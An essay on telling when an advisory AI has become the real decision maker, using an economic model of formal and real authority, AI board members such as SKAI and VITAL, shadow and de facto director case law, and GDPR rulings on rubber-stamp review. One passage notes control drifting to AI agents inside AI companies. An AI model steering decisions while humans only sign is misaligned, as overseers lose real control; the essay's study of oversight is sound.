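# Detecting when an advisory AI has become the real decision maker

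## The problem of a human who signs and an AI that decides

An advisory AI is an AI system that, on paper, only makes recommendations to a human who decides. Lenders use such systems to assess loans, hospitals to read scans, and boards of directors to prepare for meetings. The arrangement is meant to keep a person in charge, because nothing happens until someone with the power to refuse has considered the system's proposal and approved it. But if that person approves everything the system proposes, their approval is only a signature on the system's decision. The two situations look much the same from outside, because the form carries the same signature whether the person spent an hour on the file or never opened it.

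Economists distinguish formal authority, the recognised right to make a decision, from real authority, effective control over the decision, whoever holds the right. The standard account is Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), which starts with familiar examples from companies. Shareholders have limited control over their board, top executives may dominate that board, and the executives often approve their divisions' proposals without forming a judgment on them. Everyone in that chain keeps the right to say no. Aghion and Tirole argue that superiors lose control because they defer to subordinates who know more.

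### How real authority moves to the adviser

Their model has two parties. The principal (a board, say) holds the formal authority, and the agent (a manager) looks for projects and recommends one. There are at least three candidate projects, which look the same until somebody investigates, and at least one would do serious damage. The principal's favourite project is worth B to her. If the agent's favourite is chosen, she can expect αB, where α (0 < α ≤ 1) measures how well his interests match hers.

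With probability E the principal learns what every project is worth, and otherwise she learns nothing. The agent learns the same with probability e. If the principal has the facts, she picks the project she prefers, whatever the agent recommends. If she doesn't, she approves his proposal, because it is worth αB on average, while rejecting it is worth nothing and picking blind might land on the damaging project. So the agent holds real authority whenever he has the facts and she doesn't, which happens with probability (1 − E)e.

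Suppose the agent is an AI that finds an answer in 95 cases out of 100 (e = 0.95), and the human studies one case in five closely enough to judge it (E = 0.2). The AI's share of the decisions is then (1 − 0.2) × 0.95 = 0.76. The human's own judgment decides 20 per cent of cases, and in the remaining 4 per cent nothing goes ahead because neither has an answer, although on paper the human decides every case. The table places this example between two others, with all values chosen only for illustration.

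| Situation | E | e | AI settles | Human settles | Nothing goes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak AI, attentive human | 0.60 | 0.50 | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| The case above | 0.20 | 0.95 | 76% | 20% | 4% |
| Better AI, human reads less | 0.05 | 0.99 | 94% | 5% | 1% |

The two changes in the table, a better AI and a human who reads less, tend to occur together. In the model, the principal keeps investigating until the burden of a little more effort equals (1 − αe)B, the gap between what she gets with the facts and what she can expect without them. Take α = 0.9. With a weak agent (e = 0.5) the gap is 0.55B; with a strong one (e = 0.95) it is 0.145B, about a quarter as much. Careful reading is therefore worth less when the adviser is better, so a sensible human does less of it. Overload and urgency also reduce reading by making it more burdensome. Aghion and Tirole mention directors who wait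 for the documents before they engage with the annual report, and who by then usually have little option but to approve it.

The principal can still be right to defer. With the same numbers, and ignoring the cost of effort, she can expect 0.88B if she approves what she has not checked, against 0.2B if she refuses everything she has not investigated herself. She loses out when the agent's favourite project is the wrong one for her. In the simplest version of the model, α is also the probability that both parties prefer the same project, so a tenth of the AI's 76 per cent, or between seven and eight of every hundred decisions, go to a project that is worth nothing to the principal who approved it.

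The same version shows why the agreement rate, the share of final decisions that match the AI's recommendation, is weak evidence of the AI's real authority. When the AI makes a recommendation, a human who studies every case agrees with it 90 per cent of the time, because their preferences coincide that often. A human who studies one case in five agrees 98 per cent of the time. The AI's real authority is zero with the first human and 76 per cent with the second, but the agreement rates differ by only eight percentage points.

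Only part of the model applies to software. The model's agent has private benefits, such as a career to advance, and works harder when the principal interferes less, whereas an AI's e depends on its data, its design and what its provider spent on it. The mismatch that α measures still applies, since a system can pursue a target that is close to what the organisation wants but not the same. Aghion and Tirole also note an exception that matters for anyone designing a review. If the agent can supply evidence that the principal can verify, even an uninformed principal can withhold approval until the agent has ruled out the damaging option, which gives her veto some force.

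### Automation bias

In the model, the principal defers only when she knows she lacks the facts, and she always follows her own view once she has done the reading. Real people are also subject to automation bias, the tendency to give an automated system's output more weight than it deserves. They accept a wrong recommendation with the contrary evidence in front of them, or miss a problem because the system raised no alarm. This affects people who read the file as well as those who do not, so it raises the AI's real authority above (1 − E)e. If the human in the worked case gave up her own view for the AI's in a quarter of the cases she had studied, the AI's share would rise from 76 to about 81 per cent.

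*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) argues that in research teams that include AI, human approval has substance only when the approver can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and override the recommendation in practice. Otherwise the checkpoint may become "ceremonial", particularly under automation bias. The paper adds that explanations and confidence scores have not reliably improved the joint performance of people and AI, which casts doubt on the most obvious remedy.

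### AI advisers in the boardroom

A board of directors is the group that shareholders elect to direct a company or, more often, to supervise the managers who run it. It typically appoints the chief executive and approves the strategy, the accounts and the largest transactions. Directors owe the company duties of care and loyalty, and a court can hold them personally liable for a breach. Someone who wants the power without the liability therefore has a reason to stay off the board and direct it from outside. To address this, the law can treat a person as a shadow director if the appointed directors are accustomed to following that person's directions. Andrew Bell, the Chief Justice of New South Wales, concludes in *Corporate Responsibility and Directors’ Duties in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that an AI cannot be a shadow director in Australia, because the law there does not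 recognise an AI as a person. It still makes sense to ask, as a factual matter, whether a board habitually follows an AI's directions.

It is also a practical question by now. In a 2025 PwC survey of 638 directors, which Bell cites, 35 per cent said their boards had brought AI into their oversight work. Some organisations have gone further and given the system a title. The earliest well-known case is VITAL, an algorithm that the Hong Kong venture capital firm Deep Knowledge Ventures announced as a board member in 2014. Accounts of its status conflict. Bana and Julka (2026), in *The rise of AI board members*, credit it with voting rights on investments, while Bell describes an observer that had no vote and was never legally a director. The directors reportedly agreed not to invest in anything without VITAL's corroboration, which may explain the confusion. If they kept to that agreement, VITAL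 had something close to a veto, and so a good deal of real authority over what the firm did not buy, despite having no formal authority.

Later appointments sound more modest. In 2024 International Holding Company, a large listed group in Abu Dhabi, created a board seat for a non-voting AI observer named Aiden Insight, which offers analysis and recommendations during discussions. In the same year the Real Estate Institute of New South Wales introduced Alice Ing, a ChatGPT-based adviser to its board, and promised that it would point out decisions at odds with the institute's mission. Diligent, whose software many listed companies use to run their board meetings, now sells an "AI Board Member" that analyses board papers and identifies risks before and during meetings. In April 2026 Lloyds Banking Group began a trial of a tool from Board Intelligence, mostly to help executives prepare. These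 descriptions specify each system's formal role but not how often the directors would have decided otherwise without it. A tool that summarises the papers may affect the outcome more than a named observer with a seat on the board.

One court record shows an executive who followed AI advice closely. Krafton, a South Korean games publisher, had bought a studio on terms that could require it to pay another $250 million. Bell recounts that Krafton's chief executive thought the deal was a bad one and asked the company's lawyers for a way out. They warned that dismissing the studio's key employees would not end the obligation and would expose the company to a lawsuit. He turned to ChatGPT, followed almost all of its recommendations, and lost in the Delaware Court of Chancery in 2026. His compliance does not establish that ChatGPT was running Krafton, because he wanted to escape the payment before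 he consulted it, and it advised him on how to do so. He had gone ahead despite his lawyers' warning, and his compliance alone cannot show whether a similar warning from ChatGPT would have stopped him.

### The AI with a vote

Samruk-Kazyna, the holding company for many of Kazakhstan's largest state enterprises, has an AI called SKAI as a board member. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) introduced SKAI as a "digital independent member" with voting rights, and Marabai (2025), in *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?*, reported the same for Euronews. Two other documents support the claim of membership. The fund's annual report, in its chapter *Board of Directors and its Committees*, dates SKAI's election to 26 September 2025. A stock exchange notice of May 2026, KASE's *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed*, gives the board "eight people",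 a total that is correct only if SKAI is counted. SKAI's independence is less clear, because the fund's sustainability report, in the chapter *Board of Directors*, names four independent directors, all of them human.

How SKAI has used its vote is less clear. At its first meeting, SKAI reported that the fund's purchases from domestic producers had grown by 75 per cent, to 721 billion tenge, according to the government's notice, *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025). Any adviser might give such a briefing. According to the annual report, SKAI took part in six of the seven meetings after its election. The board met in person only five times in 2025 and held its other meetings by absentee ballot, so SKAI must have taken part in at least one by ballot, which a person presumably had to submit.

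In *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, Ospanov (2025), a lawyer at the Kazakh firm Unicase, points out that Kazakh company law allows only natural persons to be directors and forbids them to delegate their functions. Samruk-Kazyna has answered that its sole shareholder, the government, elects the board. Ospanov replies that a rule about who elects directors does not change who is eligible, and asks who would sign SKAI's ballot. SKAI may not keep its seat in any case. *Kazakhstan Rethinks the Future of Its $96 Billion State Fund* (Smolina, 2026) reports that the president ordered an overhaul of the fund on 1 December 2026, after its chief executive was detained in a corruption inquiry.

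A voting AI poses a different problem from an advisory one. If SKAI's vote is valid, SKAI openly holds a share of the formal authority, and the dispute is about whether the law allows it. An advisory AI has no formal authority, so any power it has is missing from the official record. SKAI's vote is also a poor guide to its influence, because SKAI is an advisory AI too. One vote in eight seldom carries a motion, but the government says SKAI can produce recommendations on every agenda item for the seven human members to read before they vote.

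### What depends on who decides

Accountability is the most immediate concern. Bana and Julka state the usual legal position that directors cannot delegate their duties to an AI, and that they remain responsible however much it shapes their deliberations. This rule gives injured parties someone to pursue, but it assumes that the person who signs could have decided otherwise on the merits. Zheng and colleagues warn that where this is untrue, people may be held responsible for outcomes they could not meaningfully control. The organisation that built or configured the system may have done more to determine the outcome than anyone who signed.

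An organisation that treats human review as a safeguard will tolerate more mistakes from the AI, but if the reviewers only sign, they catch none of them. Bell cites two older scandals to show the harm that uncritical reliance on automated systems can do: Robodebt, the Australian government's scheme of automated welfare debts, and Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system, which led to the wrongful prosecution of hundreds of people. Neither involved a modern AI adviser, but in both, people treated a computer's figures as fact and acted on them against individuals who disputed them.

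The slowest consequence is that humans lose control without anyone choosing it. Authority can pass to an AI without a vote or a change of contract, simply because the system improves and the people who read its advice turn to more useful work. They keep the formal right to override the AI, but using it takes knowledge of the cases, which they lose when they stop reading them. By the time they want to take a decision back, they may be unable to judge what should replace it. The stakes are higher still when the advisers are AI agents working inside companies that build AI, because the decisions there include how to train and supervise the next systems.

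## How courts find that an unappointed person directs a company

Courts usually have to identify a hidden decision maker after a company has failed. A liquidator, who winds up an insolvent company and collects what he can for its creditors, looks for someone to make good the losses and finds that the registered directors did as someone else told them. To pursue that person under English law, the liquidator can try to prove that he was a shadow director, or that he was a de facto director, who did a director's work without a valid appointment.

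Both findings depend on what people did, whatever their titles. Since the 1980s, judges have had to work out which emails, payments and meetings show who was deciding. Their reasoning is useful for detecting when an advisory AI has become the real decision maker, even if, as Bell concludes for Australia, an AI cannot itself be a shadow director.

### The definition and how to prove it

Under section 251 of the UK Companies Act 2006, a person is a shadow director of a company if its directors "are accustomed to act" in accordance with that person's "directions or instructions". The most relevant exception here is for professional advisers. Others cover government ministers who give guidance and people who exercise powers under a statute. For certain purposes, a parent company is also not a shadow director of its subsidiary merely because the subsidiary's directors follow its instructions.

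In Re Hydrodam (Corby) Ltd (1994), Mr Justice Millett broke the definition into steps. Mrs Justice Rose still quoted them when she gave the High Court's judgment in *Smithton Ltd v Naggar* (2013). The claimant has to prove:

1. who the company's directors are, whether or not anyone validly appointed them;
2. that the defendant told those directors how to act, alone or with others;
3. that they acted as he told them;
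4. that they were accustomed to do so.

A claim can fail on any of these requirements. An investor may give a board many orders, but the claim fails if the board ignores them. It also fails if the board followed a consultant's directions only once, even on a large deal, because one instance does not establish a habit.

Millett then described the necessary pattern as one in which the board "did not exercise any discretion or judgment of its own". Taken literally, this means that someone is a shadow director only if the board rubber-stamps his instructions. Vistra's *The Deverell case*, a note from a firm that supplies professional directors, collects stronger images from other judges of the time, including Mr Justice Harman's description of the shadow director as a "puppet master" and the board as his "cat's paw". If the law required this degree of control, a board could protect the person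 behind it by holding a real discussion before agreeing with him.

### When advice counts as a direction

The Court of Appeal rejected that reading in *Secretary of State for Trade and Industry v Deverell* (2000), which is still the leading English authority. The government wanted the courts to disqualify John Deverell and Peter Hopkins from running companies, arguing that they had been shadow directors. The trial judge, Judge Cooke, had looked for a board that did what the shadow director told it and exercised no substantial judgment of its own. Lord Justice Morritt held that Cooke had added a requirement that Parliament had not enacted.

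Morritt started from the purpose of the legislation, which is to identify those, other than professional advisers, who have "real influence" in a company's affairs. The influence need not cover everything the company does, so someone who dictates its borrowing but ignores its marketing can still be a shadow director. CMS's *Shadow directors*, a law firm's note on the case, adds that the influence should cover the company's core activities.

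The court decides objectively, on all the evidence, whether a message amounts to a direction. The claimant need not prove that the sender expected obedience or that the directors felt they had to obey. Morritt thought that in most cases it would be enough to prove "the communication and its consequence". What the parties called the message is only one factor. This part of the judgment transfers easily to software, because a claimant would not have to prove what an AI expected when it produced a recommendation, which nobody can show. Labelling the AI's report "for information only" would not settle the matter.

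Advice can count as a direction. Morritt observed that advice, directions and instructions are all forms of guidance. He also reasoned that Parliament would hardly have exempted professional advice if advice could never make someone a shadow director.

Morritt accepted that a claimant who proves the directors surrendered their discretion will normally succeed. But the claimant can also succeed without proving this. If the directors usually took a person's advice, it does not matter that they used their own judgment when he offered none. Nor does the claimant have to show that their compliance was "mechanical rather than considered". Morritt warned against words such as "puppet" because they imply more control than the definition requires. He thought even "shadow" could mislead, because an owner who lives abroad and openly tells a local board what to do may be a shadow director.

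The judgment alarmed people who advise wealthy owners. According to Vistra, tax advisers had generally thought that an owner ran little risk as long as the directors gave independent thought to his requests. After Deverell, a person might become a shadow director just because the board regularly approved his proposals. Vistra also reports a view that the decision went too far, which has some merit. A competent board with a good adviser will agree with him most of the time, just as the human who studies every case in the Aghion and Tirole example agrees with a good AI nine times in ten. Deverell removed an easy defence for people who exercise influence through advice, but it gives much less guidance on how to distinguish influence from two parties reaching the same sensible conclusion.

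### How much of the board, and from what date

Boards normally decide by majority, but section 251 refers simply to "the directors". In *Ultraframe (UK) Ltd v Fielding* (2005), Mr Justice Lewison concluded that it is enough for a "governing majority" of the board to be accustomed to act at the person's direction. He admitted that the words are awkward to read as "some of the directors". However, many boards include someone who does nothing. If the definition required every director to follow the outsider, one idle member who followed nobody would let an outsider who controlled the company escape the definition. Mr Justice Morgan later set out Lewison's reasoning in the High Court's judgment in *Instant Access Properties Limited v Rosser* (2018). *Lord v Sinai Securities* (2004) is the usual authority for the similar idea of a consistent majority.

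The word "consistent" matters when a group takes advice. Suppose a board has five members and the same three always vote as an outsider suggests. The outsider controls the board, however the other two vote. If he instead persuades a different three each month, after an argument, he may win just as often, but it is much harder to say that a governing majority habitually follows him. A count of the board's decisions would look the same in both cases, so the investigator needs the individual votes.

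Lewison held that a person becomes a shadow director only when the board's obedience becomes customary, rather than from the first instruction, and that this finding does not invalidate earlier transactions. Anyone who applies the test must therefore find a date, or at least a period, by which agreement on particular occasions had become habitual compliance. The judgments give no minimum number of decisions or months.

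Even if a company's directors habitually follow a shadow director's instructions, that person may have had no part in a particular decision, such as a contract that ruined the company. In Instant Access, Morgan considered the defendants' whole history with the company relevant, because a single episode may make sense only in light of what came before. But he said he should also focus on the particular decision under challenge, and ask whether the defendants had given directions about it and whether the directors had acted on those directions.

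### Whether the direction caused the decision

Australian law uses slightly looser words than section 251. The directors must be accustomed to act in accordance with a person's "instructions or wishes", as Bright Law's *Could a lender become a shadow director of a debtor?* explains. In Buzzle Operations v Apple Computer Australia, the New South Wales courts prevented this wording from catching more people, even though almost everyone who deals with a company has wishes about what it does. Apple won at trial in 2010 and on appeal in 2011.

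Six resellers of Apple products merged in 2000 to form Buzzle. William Fry's *Shadow Directors* (2012) describes Apple as heavily involved, advising on the structure of the merger and the new company's financial systems, and supplying stock on credit secured by a charge over Buzzle's assets. By November 2000 Buzzle was insolvent but still trading. Apple appointed receivers the following March. According to Lavan's *The dangers of lurking in the shadows*, the liquidators later sued Apple and its finance director, James Likidis, arguing that they were shadow directors and therefore liable for letting the company trade while insolvent.

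The Court of Appeal began from the principle that a board can generally follow someone's advice without making that person a shadow director. Bright Law's *Buzzle shadow director appeal dismissed* reports that the court then considered advisers with a genuine interest of their own. A board that tends to follow its bank's advice to avoid angering the bank does not, for that reason alone, make the bank a shadow director. Lewison had said much the same in Ultraframe. A lender can watch what happens to its money and attach conditions to its support without becoming a shadow director, even if the directors feel they have little practical choice. A customer large enough to dictate terms to its suppliers is in a similar position.

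These propositions rest on a requirement of causation. The directors must act because of the other person's instruction, and it is not enough that their act matches that person's wishes. Mondaq's *Not buzzing at shadows* concludes from this that directors who decide that compliance is in the company's best interests have made the decision themselves.

The reasoning in Buzzle is in tension with Deverell. If directors read an adviser's proposal each month, think about it, conclude that it is good for the company and adopt it, Morritt would say that their thinking does not protect the adviser, because directors can consider a proposal and still be complying with it. The reasoning in Buzzle suggests that the directors made the decision. The facts explain part of the difference. A lender bargains with the board, and the directors weigh the consequences of refusing. An adviser of the kind Morritt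 had in mind has no separate bargain to strike and affects the company only through his guidance. An advisory AI is closer to that adviser, since it has no loan to call in and no supplies to withhold. The lender cases therefore give little help to an organisation that wants to explain away a perfect record of compliance with an AI.

The point about causation does apply to an advisory AI. A committee that works out its own view and then finds that the AI agrees has not acted on the AI's direction, however often this happens. To distinguish that committee from one that simply follows the AI, an investigator has to know what each would have done with different advice. Courts can rarely observe this, so they infer it from occasions when the adviser and the directors wanted different things. Without such occasions, the inference is weak.

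Mr Justice Finn came closest to the underlying question in Australian Securities Commission v AS Nominees (1995), which concerned the same statutory idea and which Morritt cited with approval. Finn asked where, "for some or all purposes", the "focus of effective decision-making" lies. That is very nearly what economists mean by real authority. The phrase "some or all purposes" is useful because it allows different answers for different parts of a company's business. An investigator who adopts Finn's question knows what to look for, but still needs the details of the other cases to know what would prove it.

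### The exception for professional advisers

Under section 251, a person is not a shadow director "by reason only" that the directors act on advice given in a professional capacity. A sensible board follows its lawyers' advice on the law and usually follows its accountants' advice on the accounts, so without this exception a cautious company's solicitor would be its shadow director.

Because of the word "only", the exception removes one ground for the finding and leaves the others, so professionals have no general immunity. An accountant who advises on how to record a debt is safe, but if he also tells the directors which creditors to pay and they habitually do so, a court can consider that conduct separately. The published summary of Deverell refers to advisers who keep to "their usual professional practice". A grand or technical job description does not protect someone who goes further.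 In Instant Access, one defendant, Bradley Rosser, described himself as a "strategic sounding board" for the directors, but Morgan found that he had been giving them instructions.

Applying the exception to an advisory AI without considering why it exists would be a mistake. A solicitor or an auditor works within a recognised field, owes duties to the client and usually answers to a professional body. Because someone other than the board is already accountable for the advice, the law can safely leave such people out of section 251. An organisation that exempted its AI as an expert adviser would exclude the system it set out to examine. The exception is still a useful reminder that well-run companies regularly rely on expert advice, and that this reliance is not in itself a cause for alarm.

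### Doing the director's work

Under section 250 of the same Act, "director" includes anyone occupying the position of director, "by whatever name called". For more than a century, judges applied the term de facto director only to people whose appointment was defective or had ended. The wider use dates from Re Lo-Line Electric Motors (1988), in which the court applied the term to someone who had taken part in running the company without ever being appointed.

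The Supreme Court considered what makes someone a de facto director in *Holland v The Commissioners for Her Majesty's Revenue and Customs* (2010). Michael Holland and his wife had set up 42 companies to employ contractors, most of them in information technology, and to pay them partly in dividends. The only director of each company was another company, Paycheck (Directors Services) Ltd, of which the Hollands were directors. The contractors handed in timesheets, and accounting software calculated each dividend. The software then generated a purported minute of a directors' meeting with a copy of Holland's signature, which was the only authority for the payment. The tax plan behind the scheme failed, and the companies collapsed owing about £3.5 million in corporation tax. The revenue authority sought more than £3.5 million from Holland and his wife, arguing that they had been de facto directors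 of all 42 companies. The claim against his wife failed at trial, and the one against him reached the Supreme Court.

Holland won by three votes to two. The majority held that everything he had done was consistent with his position as a director of the corporate director. Lord Collins accepted that Holland took all the relevant decisions, but did not think this made him part of the governance of the 42 companies or meant that he had assumed a director's duties towards them. Lords Walker and Clarke dissented. According to Humphreys' *Company Law*, they thought that a man who deliberately procured the dividends, and had the power in practice to do so, was a de facto director regardless of the capacity in which he acted.

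Borrowing this test carries a risk, because the majority were deciding who had assumed responsibility in law, which depends partly on respect for the separate legal identity of companies. Holland had real authority over the dividends in any ordinary sense, and nobody seriously suggested that Paycheck (Directors Services) had a mind of its own. An investigator who only wants to know who decided should take a view closer to the dissenters'. A computer produced each set of minutes from a timesheet, including the signature, though the result looked like the signed record of a board's decision.

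Judges have declined to set a single test for de facto directorship. In an earlier case that the Supreme Court approved, Mr Justice Jacob listed some relevant factors: whether the company presented the person as a director, whether he used the title, whether he had proper information such as management accounts, and whether he had to make major decisions. The court then asks, as a jury might, whether he was part of the "corporate governing structure". Mayer Brown's *Appeal Court Guidance On De Facto Directors* (2014) sets out the practical guidance that Lady Justice Arden added when Smithton reached the Court of Appeal in 2014. A person's honest belief that he was not acting as a director is no defence. The court looks at the cumulative effect of what he did, although in an exceptional case one act might be enough. Someone whom the directors only consult, or whose approval they seek, is not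 in general a director, because he is not making the decision.

The difference from shadow directorship is that a de facto director does the work, while a shadow director steers the people who do it.

| | Shadow director | De facto director |
|---|---|---|
| Part played | Tells the directors what to do | Acts as a director |
| Main thing to prove | The directors habitually follow the person's directions | The person performs a director's functions and assumes the role |
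| Typical evidence | Instructions, and what the directors did next | Negotiating contracts, choosing which creditors to pay, instructing lawyers |
| Duties to the company | Depend on the facts; normally good faith when giving directions | The same as an appointed director's |

The categories of de facto director and shadow director overlap, and one person can be both at once. In *Re Kaytech International plc* (1999), Lord Justice Robert Walker observed that both involve an allegation of real influence in a company's governance, and that this influence may be open, concealed or a mixture. But influence alone does not prove either. In a 2012 dispute over the company Coroin, a judge refused to let a claimant argue that Sir David Barclay had been a de facto director, because he had attended no board meetings and had given only sporadic instructions to a few directors. The claim that he was a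 shadow director went to trial and also failed.

An AI whose recommendations go to a committee for signature resembles a shadow director. If the organisation later has software carry out the recommendations unless somebody objects, the AI is acting directly, and evidence of how the committee responds to advice will no longer be enough to show whether the AI is the real decision maker.

### What the evidence looked like

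Smithton shows that a person can appear to have a lot of control over a company without a court finding that they direct it. The company, then called Hobart, was a London broker that arranged contracts for difference, in which one party pays the other the change in a share's price. Guy Naggar chaired the group that held just over half of Hobart's votes, and companies connected with him were its second-largest source of business. When the group collapsed in July 2008, those companies could not pay what they owed, and Hobart claimed £4.7 million from Naggar personally, arguing in part that he had been its de facto or shadow director.

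Hobart's chief executive testified that everyone knew to do what Naggar asked. Rose gave such statements little weight, because nobody can disprove a witness's account of what he always thought, and looked instead at particular incidents. Naggar had approved a contract for a trading platform that cost £47,000, plus £144,000 a year, but Hobart was then still a division of a company where he was a director, and that company had to find the money. He had also approved spending on furniture and refurbishment after Hobart became independent, but the joint venture agreement reserved large commitments of that kind to the majority shareholder. An email had asked whether he was content with a piece of art for the office, but Rose observed that few directors would concern themselves with such a thing.

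The daily reports on clients' positions looked more promising for Hobart. Naggar read them carefully and chased any that failed to arrive. About 200 were in evidence. He had written comments on 16, of which 12 dated from before Hobart was a separate company. Rose accepted that Naggar had also commented by telephone and in person, but the written comments were single lines about whether clients had put up enough security, as one would expect from the chairman of a shareholder that stood to lose its investment. Rose found the evidence of one of the group's nominated directors particularly convincing. The director said that Naggar was bored by detail and that "In your hands" was his favourite phrase when the director raised a problem.

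Rose called this exercise "hat identification" because a person may deal with a company as its customer, lender or shareholder, and the court has to determine in which role he acted. If that remains unclear, he gets the benefit of the doubt. Naggar had several roles, which explained nearly everything he did. The Court of Appeal agreed that his conduct did not go beyond what one would expect of a major client who also chaired the majority shareholder. Giving the benefit of the doubt protects people from liability for a role they may never have taken on. An organisation checking its own AI has less reason to do this, because a mistaken finding would only lead to unnecessary checks.

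Instant Access had a different outcome, on facts that look similar at first. The company earned commission on homes that its members bought as investments, and shared it with two offshore companies in which Rosser and James Moore had interests. Neither was on the board for most of the period in dispute. One director was Maria Gifford, an accountant with a small practice and no real business experience. The other was a company, Lumley, and the man who acted for it admitted in his witness statement that it took instructions from Rosser and, less often, from Moore. The chief operating officer had described Rosser as "effectively CEO" and later tried to soften that description, but in cross-examination he accepted it again and agreed that everyone did what Rosser said.

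Morgan also had a note from Gifford's computer, according to which Rosser had the final say on all contracts and drove decisions on dividends and senior pay. He treated it with care because it was written in 2008, after Rosser had left, when the people still at the company had a motive to blame him. But the other documents and testimony supported many of its points. Some evidence also favoured Rosser. He could not sign on the company's bank accounts, and according to the chief operating officer he had no role in finance or tax. According to the note, he gave updates at board meetings, which Morgan thought could count either way, since reporting to a board is different from instructing it.

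Morgan found that Gifford did not always follow Rosser and Moore's directions and that they lacked complete control over her. She was nevertheless accustomed to act on their directions, and he held that they were shadow directors for at least some of the company's activities. They were not de facto directors and had no need to be, because Gifford and Lumley followed their instructions on anything that required a board decision. An organisation therefore cannot rebut a finding of habitual compliance by pointing to a few overrides.

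The contrast with Smithton is due in large part to the appointed directors. Naggar's nominees had long experience on many boards, and Rose believed that they knew when to use their own judgment. Gifford was on the board because it did not suit Rosser or Moore to be there, and nobody expected her to manage the business. In each case the judge considered whether the people with formal authority were able to decide, why they had been chosen, and how often they agreed with the person behind them. An investigator can examine the same things about the humans who review an AI's recommendations, without needing access to the AI.

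More recent cases rely heavily on practical control, especially of money. Solicitors Journal's *Cavendish IP Solutions v On and On Consultants* reports on a company whose board never met and whose nominal director followed orders. The man giving the orders decided which creditors to pay, instructed the solicitors, dealt with employment contracts and directed the company into liquidation. Because the board left no record of its decisions, the court had to judge by who did these things, and it found him to be both a shadow and a de facto director.

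Records can also be lost when the person whose influence is in question controls them. Taylor Wessing's *Disqualified director found to be a de facto director* (2024) concerns Lime and Black BPS, a company that went into liquidation in 2022 after what its liquidators suspected was a large VAT fraud. On paper, Mr Mistry was an outside supplier of payroll services to the company's clients. A 12-year disqualification barred him from being a director, but the court found that he had been one in fact. The liquidators alleged, among other things, that he had deleted an online folder of the company's documents. An organisation has a version of the same problem if its AI system keeps the only log of the advice it gives.

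An appointed director does not escape liability just because someone else was also directing the company. On 21 November 2025 the High Court gave judgment in *James Kaye & Ors v Vision Payroll Limited & Ors* (2025), a claim by the liquidators of SJ Pay, from which more than £12.2 million had gone to a connected business. According to Mills & Reeve's *Court holds directors liable for £12.2m diversion of company funds* (2026), the court held both Shahid Urrehman, a de facto director, and Shams Urrehman, a formally appointed director, personally liable.

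## How other areas of law tell a human decision from a rubber stamp

A claim of shadow directorship usually concerns how a company was run over months or years. Someone refused a bank loan may complain about a single decision, saying that a computer made it and the employee who signed it contributed nothing. If that is true, data protection law gives the person certain rights, so regulators and courts have had to work out how much an employee must do before a decision counts as human. Judges had faced similar questions much earlier, in disputes over planning permission and company tax, where the suspected decision maker was another minister or a firm of accountants.

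### "Solely automated" decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. The GDPR's examples include the automatic refusal of an online credit application. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the result.

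In 2017, the EU's data protection authorities issued guidelines requiring human involvement to be meaningful, as Rijo (2026) recounts in *Explaining automated decision-making*. Under those guidelines, a decision still falls under Article 22 if the reviewer rubber-stamps every score. Read literally, the word "solely" would let an organisation avoid the article by paying someone to click "approve".

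In 2019 the British regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), advised organisations to flag reviewers who routinely agree with an AI system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs (Data Protection Report, *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making*, 2019). Such reviewers' decisions may count as solely automated. Combining the two signs is sensible because routine agreement alone proves little, though it is a reason to ask what the reviewer did.

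Article 22 covers much of what lenders, employers and public agencies use advisory AI for. Because it protects individuals, it does not cover an AI that advises a board on an acquisition.

### When a score is already the decision

SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks and other businesses. A woman whom the courts call OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some of it. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers made the decisions.

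That was formally true, but the EU's Court of Justice rejected the argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call the SCHUFA ruling. The ruling divides Article 22 into three conditions: there must be a decision, it must be produced by automated processing alone, and it must have legal or comparably serious effects on the person. The court held that the score itself could meet all three if the bank "draws strongly" on it.

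The CJEU did not consider how carefully the bank's staff read the applications. SCHUFA produced the score automatically, which satisfied the condition about automated processing whatever anyone at the bank did later. The bank's behaviour mattered only to the condition about effects, and the German court had found that an insufficient score led the bank to refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases". The CJEU concluded that a score with such a "determining role" is itself a decision.

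The court also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, applicants could not get the explanation they have a right to. SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring to them, and the bank generally lacks the information to do so. The same problem can arise when a company buys an advisory AI from an outside provider.

The ruling is weaker evidence about who decides than it looks. Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholarship, points out that the conclusion depends on a factual finding about how banks used the scores. The CJEU took that finding from the German court. It set no percentage for "almost all" and did not ask whether loan officers would have refused the same people without the score. People with low scores may well be poor risks however their files are read, in which case a diligent officer and a lazy one would both refuse nearly all of them.

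The finding also covers only insufficient scores. A bank might refuse almost everyone with a low score while its staff use their own judgment about everyone else. The score would then settle most refusals and few approvals, and an overall agreement rate would not show the difference. Mr Justice Finn's phrase "for some or all purposes", from the Australian shadow director case, fits this situation well.

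### The Uber drivers

Four drivers challenged Uber in the Netherlands after it closed their accounts for alleged fraud. Software had flagged each of them, and two members of Uber's risk team had then made the final decision. Uber's internal rules required those employees to analyse other facts before confirming fraud. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court was satisfied with this process and accepted a unanimous decision by two employees as meaningful human intervention, according to *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision-making Uber* (van Helden, 2021).

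In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed about three of the four drivers. The law firm summary *Uber judgment* (BDK Advokati) reports that Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the decisions. The court also saw no evidence that Uber had contacted the three drivers or heard their side. It found that the reviews by the risk team, based in Krakow according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, were not much more than "a purely symbolic act". The translation is by Fountain Court (2023), the chambers of a barrister who advised the drivers' lawyer.

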